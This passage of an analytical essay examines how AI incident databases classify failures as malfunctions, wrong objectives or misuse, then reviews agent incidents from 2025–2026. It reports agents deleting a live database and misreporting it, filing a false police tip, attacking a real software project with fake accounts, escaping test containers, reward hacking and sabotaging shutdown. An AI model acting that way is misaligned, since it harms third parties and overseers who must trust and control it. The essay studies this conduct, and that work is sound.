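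Companies know about many failures that never reach the press. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor explains that a written account of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the firms best able to explain a failure have reason not to document it. Many firms instead collect bug reports and user complaints. Most of these probably concern malfunctions, which would make the public count of malfunctions too low. Misaligned behaviour is more likely to be published because AI developers also report it as research.

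Voluntary disclosure has done little to fill the gap. The AI Incident Database began tagging companies' responses in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents, and 97% of the tagged reports were not official responses as the database defines them. Financial filings are not much help either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the disclosures of companies registered with the US securities regulator. When a filing omitted an incident, the comparison could not show whether the company had borne no cost or had not disclosed it.

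### Causes that outsiders cannot see

A news story can usually show that a system's output was wrong, but rarely what the developers had trained the system to predict or how they had weighed one kind of error against another. Someone classifying the story will therefore tend to call the failure a malfunction, even if the system perfectly met a bad target. In the case of Britain's voice check, much remains unknown even after years of litigation and an official audit.

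The AI Incident Database has a scheme for technical causes that sensibly marks each cause as known or potential and keeps the passage that supports it. But Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 the scheme covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents. Atherton and McGregor use the broad label "failure" for harmful behaviour contrary to the intended task *or* reasonable expectations. The second criterion would include the health score, so a count of "failures" can include cases that aren't malfunctions.

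Language models also classify some incident records, which can add errors. In the entry on OpenAI's agents, the OECD's software labeled the conduct "a misuse or malfunction of the AI system", while noting that OpenAI had framed it as misalignment. If OpenAI is right, both labels are wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to relabel 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. The Initiative reports in a forthcoming article that the model agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but states on its main page that no systematic validation is complete. There is no good evidence on the direction of any bias in these models. Their mistakes are still a worry because a single model can repeat the same mistake across the whole collection, whereas human coders differ from one another.

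The net effect of these distortions can't be calculated. The recorded number of malfunctions is surely too low, but their share relative to wrong objectives could be too high or too low. The record probably understates wrong objectives in systems that rank or score people, because the harm is slow and the target is hidden. It probably understates malfunctions in office software and chatbots, because nobody reports them.

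### Records with a duty to report

Some American regulators require companies to report incidents, so their records don't depend on news coverage. Medical-device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that injured nobody if it would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. These reports capture many of the near misses that news-based collections leave out. They are less useful for identifying causes, and the FDA cautions that a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. The rule also defines malfunction partly as failure to meet performance specifications, which a device with a badly chosen target could still meet in full.

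In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain car crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. For driver assistance, the order covers systems in use within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not they contributed to it. The reports therefore establish that the software was on, but not that it failed.

Investigations provide far more information about causes. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae (2022), who used official reports on the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Few entries in the AI Incident Database are backed by a comparable investigation. Investigators also depend on companies to hand over data. A September 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor reports that Tesla withheld key data on two fatal crashes in which its driving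 software was active.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Harm from a wrong objective can qualify as easily as harm from a malfunction, for example if a hiring system discriminates because its training target implies that it should. Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, and less for deaths and the most serious disruptions. They must then investigate, which should produce the causal account that news reports lack.

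In notes from 2026, McGregor is cautious about how much mandatory incident reporting will reveal. The EU's rules and California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, so they would again leave out everyday malfunctions. As of June 2026, the infrastructure to collect and share such reports at scale didn't exist. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts will be missing under any reporting rules, because companies may not have logged them or may have lost the logs.

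Aviation also has the advantage of a record of how much people fly. McGregor told Basu in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that the American government knows how safe flying is per mile. AI incident databases have no comparable count of decisions made or questions answered, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them.

### A checklist for reading the percentages

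Before relying on a percentage from any of these sources, a reader should check:

1. **The total.** Find out whether it includes hazards, controversies and misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tags about half of incidents as intentional, so leaving those out would roughly double the share of every unintentional kind.
2. **The unit.** A share of entries says nothing about the share of people harmed.
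3. **The sample.** Check the date of the data, which entries the analyst classified, and whether editors had recently searched one country or industry.
4. **The label.** "Failure" may include wrong objectives, and a case may belong under two headings.
5. **The evidence for the cause.** An official investigation deserves more weight than a news summary, and the count should allow "undetermined".
6. **The classifier.** If a language model assigned the labels, look for a published comparison with human experts on the same categories.
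7. **The claim.** A share of recorded incidents is not a failure rate, which also requires the number of times people used the system.

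## How many recorded harms come from each kind of failure

Researchers who have counted recorded AI incidents attribute anywhere from 15% to 50% of them to malfunctions, and anywhere from under 1% to 84% to misaligned or badly specified AI. Most of these researchers used the same database, so much of the spread must come from how they chose their samples and defined their labels. Once those choices are clear, the counts support fairly firm conclusions that malfunctions make up a large part of the record and that misuse has been growing faster. They provide very little evidence about wrong objectives, because hardly anyone has tried to count those cases.

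### Malfunctions in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists totals for 988 entries that software has sorted by type of risk. The label closest to malfunction is "lack of capability or robustness", for systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. It is the most common narrow label, covering 253 incidents, or 26%. Several narrow labels for misuse together cover 283 incidents, 193 of them fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

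Malfunctions and wrong objectives don't involve an intention to harm, so the 560 incidents that the software tagged as unintentional are a fairer base for comparing the two. If all 253 capability failures are among them, malfunctions account for about 45% of the unintended incidents in this set. The database has also grown since the set was drawn from it, and held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

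Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them, or 45%, to "AI failure". Allowing for sampling error, between 38% and 51% of the whole database would probably fit that description. The figure is higher than MIT's because Hoffmann allows an incident to have several causes and counts biased output as an AI failure.

One of Hoffmann's examples is a plain malfunction. An Arkansas formula for allocating home care mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Hoffmann also cites COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. It wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. We can't tell from unequal error rates alone whether a score predicts its target badly or predicts a badly chosen target well, so COMPAS could belong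 in either category.

The highest figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who labelled all 874 incidents that were in the database on 13 January 2025, using categories drawn from interviews with 16 software developers. Two of the researchers read each incident independently and then settled any disagreements. They assigned "reliability and robustness" to 440 incidents, or 50%. A typical case was self-driving software that ran red lights. They assigned harmful, biased or inappropriate output to 283 incidents, irresponsible or unintended use to 270, and malicious use to 242.

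These figures add up to more than 874 because one incident could have several labels. Gao and colleagues assigned 1,350 labels across all eight categories, only a third of them for reliability. Some incidents probably received two labels for a single chain of events. For example, "irresponsible use" includes relying on a system's output without checking it, which often does harm only because the output was wrong.

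### Chatbots, deepfakes and children

Malfunctions make up a smaller share of incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) identified 499 such incidents through a manual search of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It started from Raji and colleagues' taxonomy, which covered only engineering failures, and added labels for the many incidents that depended on how people had used the product.

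Malicious use was by far the most common label, with 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, with 56 (11%), belongs to a wider group of failures in development and testing, which also includes broken safety guardrails and output that makes no sense to the user. That group totals 118 incidents (24%) and is the study's closest approximation to a count of malfunctions.

The most common kinds of failure varied with what the system produced and who was harmed. Hallucination was prevalent among the 219 incidents involving text, while malicious use, mostly deepfakes, was the most common failure for every other kind of output. Hallucination was also the failure that most often harmed a system's users, but most of the recorded harm fell on people who had never used the system, usually because someone else had used it maliciously or without disclosing it. An earlier study of 639 incidents across all kinds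 of AI found mostly non-malicious harm, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

Li and colleagues also allowed several labels per incident. For example, they recorded both a hallucination and improper use when someone presented a court with false information from a chatbot, since the harm depended both on the chatbot making something up and on the person not checking it.

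Technical failure has its smallest share in a study of children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents in which a minor suffered harm or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 of these from the OECD's monitor and gave each incident one primary failure:

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and governance | 779 | 59% |
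| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The technical failures include 128 cases of poor robustness or reliability and 47 of hallucination. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the detector's error as the primary failure, but note that the school also had no human check before the armed response.

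The 15% figure is probably too low as a measure of malfunction. The largest group includes the case of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a violation of contextual norms and not mainly a defect in the model. But if Snap wanted a chatbot that was safe for its many young users, My AI did not reliably work as intended, so the case is a malfunction as defined here.

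The figure is also uncertain. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement about the type of failure was only 0.67, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings on failure types provisional.

### Where the wrong objectives went

At most eight of the 988 incidents, or 0.8%, have the MIT scheme's label for "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", whose definition includes reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. The domain that contains this label has 261 incidents, and 253 of them are labelled as lack of capability. The other eight are split among this label and three others, which cover dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency and the welfare of AI systems.

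The recorded ratio of more than thirty malfunctions to each wrong objective understates wrong objectives, partly because the data is old. The database held only 874 incidents in January 2025, so this set of 988 probably stops before the agent incidents of 2026. The larger reason is that most wrong objectives don't look like an AI with goals of its own, so they are classified as something else. The health score, for example, was a forecast of medical bills, and anyone sorting it by the MIT scheme would put it under "unfair discrimination".

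Other schemes have no suitable label at all. The codebook for *Whose Risks Count?* asks where a harm first arose, and its "capability" layer takes in "an error, a biased output, a failure to perform". A separate question distinguishes misuse from the use that the provider intended. MIDAS and the health score would get identical answers to both questions. Applying four of the schemes to these two cases gives the following likely results:

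| Scheme | MIDAS | The health score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | Lack of capability or robustness | Unfair discrimination |
| Hoffmann | AI failure | AI failure |
| Gao and colleagues | Reliability and robustness | Harmful or biased output |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Capability | Capability |

Hoffmann would classify some other cases of wrong objectives as integration harm. For example, Starbucks used software that set shifts by predicted customer numbers, so staff schedules changed constantly and at short notice. The software was designed to cut costs and didn't account for workers' need for predictable hours. Because it worked as intended, a count of AI failures leaves it out.

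A team that has no category for wrong objectives will report no cases of them, even if it reads about many. Raji and colleagues selected the 283 cases behind their taxonomy for being failures of function, so those cases can't show what share of harms comes from each kind of failure either.

One early classification scheme did have a relevant label, "specification", which was the most common cause recorded. Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research centre where Hoffmann works, classified about 100 incidents, with two people reading each. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists specification as a cause in 45 incidents and "robustness" in 35. In 16, people could not adequately monitor or control the system, and in 22 the cause was unknown or unclear.

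This does not show that wrong objectives are the most common failure, because CSET's label covers any system whose behaviour did not match the "true intentions" of its designer or operator. Michigan did not intend to accuse honest claimants of fraud, so MIDAS fits that description as well as the health score does. The 45 incidents are therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of wrong objectives the annotators came across. The AI Incident Database's staff never presented the labels as final, and in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* they invited readers to write their own taxonomies alongside CSET's.

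CSET's annotators could confirm harm in only 41 of the 100 incidents. Fifteen were near misses, and 44 were unclear. The annotators rated the harm as negligible in 46 incidents and severe in six. Counting incidents gives all 100 the same weight.

### Counts of technical causes

The database's scheme for technical causes is called GMF, short for goals, methods and failures. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five causes that annotators most often considered almost certain to have contributed:

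| Technical cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 |
| Distributional bias | 39 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 |

Generalization failure, in which a model performs badly on cases unlike its training data, is usually a malfunction. If the classification scheme still covers the 188 incidents that Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024, generalization failure contributed to a little over a third of them. None of the five more common causes is a wrong objective, although some rarer ones might be.

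These labels are educated guesses. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe how experts assign them. An annotator first identifies what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition, then uses earlier incidents with the same purpose and general technical knowledge to work out how the system was probably built and why it probably failed. The first 41 incidents received an average of 3.78 technical causes each, and just over half of all the labels were marked "potential" instead of "known".

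This procedure could let an early diagnosis spread. If the first few annotators blame self-driving car crashes on poor generalization, later annotators who look up those crashes have a reason to do the same. Autonomous driving is the most common known purpose in the scheme, with 37 incidents, so this could noticeably affect the totals.

### The study that blamed "misaligned AI"

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite, attributing 179 of 214 workplace incidents (84%) to misaligned AI. But its definition of misalignment is much broader than pursuing the wrong goal, and includes any system that performs a task with traits different from the ones workers would have preferred.

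They began with the 1,256 incidents listed in the AI Incident Database as of November 2025 and used the language model GPT-5 to find those that had happened at work. They matched 214 of these to specific job tasks. Separately, they asked 202 workers who knew such tasks well to choose traits for an AI system doing the work, from 12 pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical.

GPT-5 then read the news reports and answered two questions for each task: whether the system had shown the trait that workers did not want, and if so, whether the incident would still have happened without it. An incident counted as misaligned if the answer was yes to the first question and no to the second. Two researchers checked the results for 100 incidents and agreed with nearly all of them.

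The method seems careful, but most of what it found would be malfunctions by the definitions used here. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the misaligned tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. In legal work, chatbots that invented court cases counted as "imaginative" where lawyers wanted "practical" ones. A South African legal team found that its research tool had made up case law for an urgent court filing, although nobody had given it the goal of inventing cases and its training had supposedly covered South African precedents.

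A few of the 179 incidents do resemble cases of a wrong objective. Amazon's software for managing its Flex delivery drivers based firing decisions mainly on punctuality, and penalised drivers for traffic, bad weather and complicated routes. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues class the software as "fast" where personnel staff wanted it to be "explainable". Measuring punctuality perfectly would not have fixed the problem, because drivers stuck in traffic would still have been penalised.

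The study also attributes the misalignment to developers in 74% of the misaligned tasks, but this figure is based on a survey that asked 197 developers which traits they would want in a system for each task. The respondents had experience with AI but had not necessarily worked on any of the systems that failed, so their answers show what developers tend to favour but cannot establish what Amazon's engineers intended.

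### Reclassifying two labels

The MIT labels offer a way to test how much the balance between malfunctions and wrong objectives depends on classification. Two of the large labels could contain either kind of failure. "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" has 115 incidents. It would include the health score, but it might also include a wrongful arrest after a bad face match, which is a malfunction. Hoffmann found at least eleven such incidents in the database. "False or misleading information" has 105 incidents. Chatbots invent facts partly because they lack the relevant information and partly because the usual tests reward guessing.

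The table shows four ways of treating these 220 incidents, on the generous assumption that all eight leftover incidents in the system-failure domain came from wrong objectives.

| Treatment of the two labels | Malfunctions | Wrong objectives | Malfunctions as a share of all 988 | Malfunctions as a share of the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count both as malfunctions | 473 | 8 | 48% | 98% |
| Leave both out | 253 | 8 | 26% | 97% |
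| Count false information as malfunction and discrimination as wrong objective | 358 | 123 | 36% | 74% |
| Count both as wrong objectives | 253 | 228 | 26% | 53% |

Counting both labels as malfunctions gives 48%, close to Hoffmann's 45%, which is based on a definition that also included bias. So the gap between Hoffmann's figure and the MIT figure of 26% seems to come mostly from classifying the same sorts of incident differently.

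The last column matters more for the charge against alignment research. Malfunctions account for either nearly all the incidents or a bare majority, depending on how someone classifies 220 of them. If both labels count as wrong objectives, reclassifying 13 of the 253 remaining malfunctions would make wrong objectives more common than malfunctions. The software worked from little more than news reports, so it could easily have made 13 such mistakes.

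The 74% estimate is the most reasonable of the four. False information is usually an error by the standard that users and developers apply to a chatbot, and unequal treatment often comes from a badly chosen target. Both assumptions are crude, but this result is harder to overturn, because 118 of the 358 malfunctions would have to be reclassified as wrong objectives. A separate label for systems that work less well for some groups also covers at least 20 incidents, most of which would add to the malfunctions. Malfunctions therefore probably outnumber wrong objectives in this record, but by about three to one rather than thirty to one.

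### Misuse is taking over the record

Both kinds of accident make up a shrinking share of recorded incidents as the share of deliberate harm grows. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, which covers a snapshot somewhat later than the set of 988, attributes 35% of all incidents to misuse and 22% to system failures. Among incidents from 2025 alone, misuse reached 57%. Of the 426 misuse cases in the snapshot, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Incidents tagged as intentional made up 51%, up from 42% in the earlier set.

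According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents caused by lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the shares for fraud and for intentional harm rose every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The repository's newer *Incident Overview* still ranks misuse first and system failures second, and deepfake video is the most common purpose of the systems involved.

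System failures fell as a share of recorded incidents, but their number held roughly steady while fraud cases increased. If the snapshot's 426 misuse cases were 35% of its incidents, it contained about 1,220 incidents, and system failures, at 22%, would come to about 270. The set of 988 incidents had 283 cases of misuse and 261 system failures. The total therefore grew by about 230, misuse by 143 and system failures by fewer than 20.

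Some of that difference may be an artefact, because the MIT team has kept revising its software and may have relabelled older incidents. The team advises treating the trends as indicative. But the rise in misuse is probably too large for relabelling alone to explain, and cheap tools for faking faces and voices are an obvious reason for it.

Recorded system failures have grown little even though far more people now use AI. Systems may have become more reliable at the tasks people give them, or journalists may have stopped reporting ordinary errors, and the labels are consistent with either explanation.

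The trend weakens one version of the critics' case, that malfunction causes most of the harm. Most of the harms recorded for 2025, counted by entries, came from people using AI to hurt or cheat others, not from systems failing at their tasks. To defend the claim, critics would have to exclude misuse or count victims instead of entries, which none of these studies did.

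## AI agents that overstepped in 2025 and 2026

Most systems in the older incident counts produced a score, a face match or a piece of text, and people then acted on it. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out many steps of a task with little supervision. If one approach fails, it can try another, so it can cause harm by persisting as well as by making mistakes. It also leaves a log, and researchers can rerun the agent from a saved point with one fact changed to test a cause they would otherwise have to guess from a news story.

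An agent may overstep because it broke down or misread its situation. Under the sorting procedure set out earlier, both are malfunctions. It may also overstep because its instructions left out a limit or because training taught it to finish the task regardless of the consequences, and both of these are wrong objectives. Better instructions should fix a missing limit, but a learned habit may need retraining.

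### A deleted database and a false police tip

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent also wrote that the data could not be restored, which was false. This was a malfunction, because the instructions were clear and the deletion did nothing to advance the task. The product also lacked a basic safeguard, since the agent had access to the app's live data while still building the app. Replit responded by separating development from live data.

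Unclear instructions explain more of a case from July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It had found a tip form and used it to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The police marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

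Filling in a form is a reasonable example of a task on a web page, so a more competent agent with the same instructions might also have sent something. But a made-up witness report in a murder case is arguably destructive, and the model failed to apply the rule it had. The case therefore belongs under both headings.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own web tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rates the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the attacks described below.

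An agent that prioritizes finishing its task would be expected to use a workaround, but an agent confused about what it may do would behave the same way. A list of actions isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic withheld details of each case to avoid exposing the sites' weaknesses.

Agents have also overstepped outside tests. Anthropic describes an agent known as MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib who had rejected its code. The agent was trying to force the maintainer to reverse the decision. If its owner had told it to fight every rejection, the case would be close to misuse, but if the owner had simply asked it to contribute code, the problem would more likely lie in the model's training.

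### The attack on a software project

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI was running a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking skill in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had run the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's account in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

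In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It made several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and it tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

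AISI bears some responsibility. It deliberately left internet access on and ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and it admitted, in a statement quoted by The Record, that these choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". They explain how Mythos 5 could reach a stranger's project, but not why it attacked one. A possible innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for a character planted in the exercise, because it called the maintainer a "persona" in its written reasoning. If it really believed this, it malfunctioned, and accurate information should have stopped it.

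### Supplying the missing facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). When a task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, the agent periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers made such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

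Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications in place, though the team counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The team also stopped the task at the same point and asked the model about the attack directly. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model could therefore draw the right conclusion from the clarifications when asked.

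A direct prohibition worked much better. When the team added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 trials. That is still too many, but the contrast suggests that the agent usually obeys a stated limit and does not infer one when its actions could hurt someone.

The model's arguments also suggest that it did not honestly misread the situation. When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign of a staged project in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of answers, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random confusion would have produced some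 mistakes in the other direction. Lack of ability is also a poor explanation, because less capable Claude models made fewer of these mistakes. The team calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" and thinks the motive was probably to complete the task.

The evidence therefore favours the explanation that the model had the wrong objective, with capturing the flag outweighing limits it could state when asked. This may be goal misgeneralisation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the training records to check.

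The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The replays were also simulations, and a model that detects this has some reason to treat the target as fictional.

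### One setup error, several causes

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts defined which systems were in scope.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* attributes the incidents to the faulty setup and rejects the idea that a model decided to break out. Anthropic's first report, in July, similarly called them closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had rerun the cases from different points and concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. All four incidents involved the same setup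 error, but the models responded to it differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In its reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often. This suggests that it misunderstood the exercise and that better instructions could have prevented the attack, although a careful agent would have checked.

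An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model stopped attacking as soon as it realized its mistake, which suggests that it had simply misread its situation. But in most of the reruns it kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies were much more likely to interpret the output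 as coming from a real system, so the model could recognise the clues but misjudged them during the task. This agrees with AISI's finding about the same model in a different exercise.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely, and an agent with no way to quit could overstep for several reasons, so the incident should stay labelled "undetermined".

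Järviniemi and colleagues cite similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The OpenAI case is the clearest example of reward hacking among these incidents. The model escaped its test container and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test it was taking (Willison, 2026).

### How much unclear instructions explain

Some apparent goal-seeking disappears when the instructions are clearer. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown and carried on, which looked like self-preservation. That July, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind noticed that the test gave the models conflicting instructions, to finish the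 problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all complied.

Palisade reported later that year that several models, including xAI's Grok 4, still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown when the prompt explicitly told them not to. The earlier instructions were ambiguous, but that did not account for every model's behaviour.

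Ambiguity probably also explains much of the behaviour of Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, but it is a weaker excuse for Mythos 5. When a model is ordered both to finish its task and to allow a shutdown, the priority is unclear unless someone specifies it. An agent in a hacking exercise on a simulated network should not need a separate order not to attack third parties, particularly when it can state, if asked, that such attacks are out of scope. Developers also can't list every limit in advance. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 five prohibitions, and the model found a harmful action that its instructions had not clearly ruled out. An agent that respects only written limits will keep finding harmful actions they don't cover, even if developers fix the prompt after each incident.

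### Rates across model generations

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the July behaviour was, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also recorded the main reason the models gave in their reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
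|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate jumped with Mythos 5 among the Claude models and then fell almost to zero, while it rose with each generation of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is not good evidence of restraint, because it mostly cited obstacles in its reasoning that a more capable model might overcome. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before they were due to end. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that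 its tool results were fabricated.

The improvement since Mythos 5 may be partly due to later Claude models recognising the test and behaving well only for it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

Anthropic found a smaller improvement than AISI did. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI had recorded attempted deliveries by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic designed its exercise so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, which may explain part of the difference. Both results show a decline, but neither gives a rate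 that would apply in other settings.

Another test, of destructive actions on live systems, measures accidents closer to Replit's. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as apparently its best-aligned release so far. Mythos 5, a later model, carried out both the AISI and PyPI attacks, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The falling rate of destructive mistakes therefore did not predict how a later model would behave in an exercise where it could reach its goal by a forbidden route.

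### Counting the incidents

All these percentages come from exercises that researchers designed to invite the behaviour. Anthropic's search of its own logs gives a rough idea of how rare the incidents were in routine testing. Its first result, as quoted by Willison, was three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five of its runs in AISI's exercise. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and the gap between them shows how much a failure rate depends on the opportunities an agent has.

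That first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

One weakness of this method is that Anthropic was checking its own products and used one of them to read the logs. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic also searched only for cases as serious as the known ones, so it could have missed lesser actions such as the police tip. The logs come mostly from testing and training, so they can't be used to estimate how often customers' agents overstep. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude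 to carry out a cyberattack.

### Records that would settle the cause

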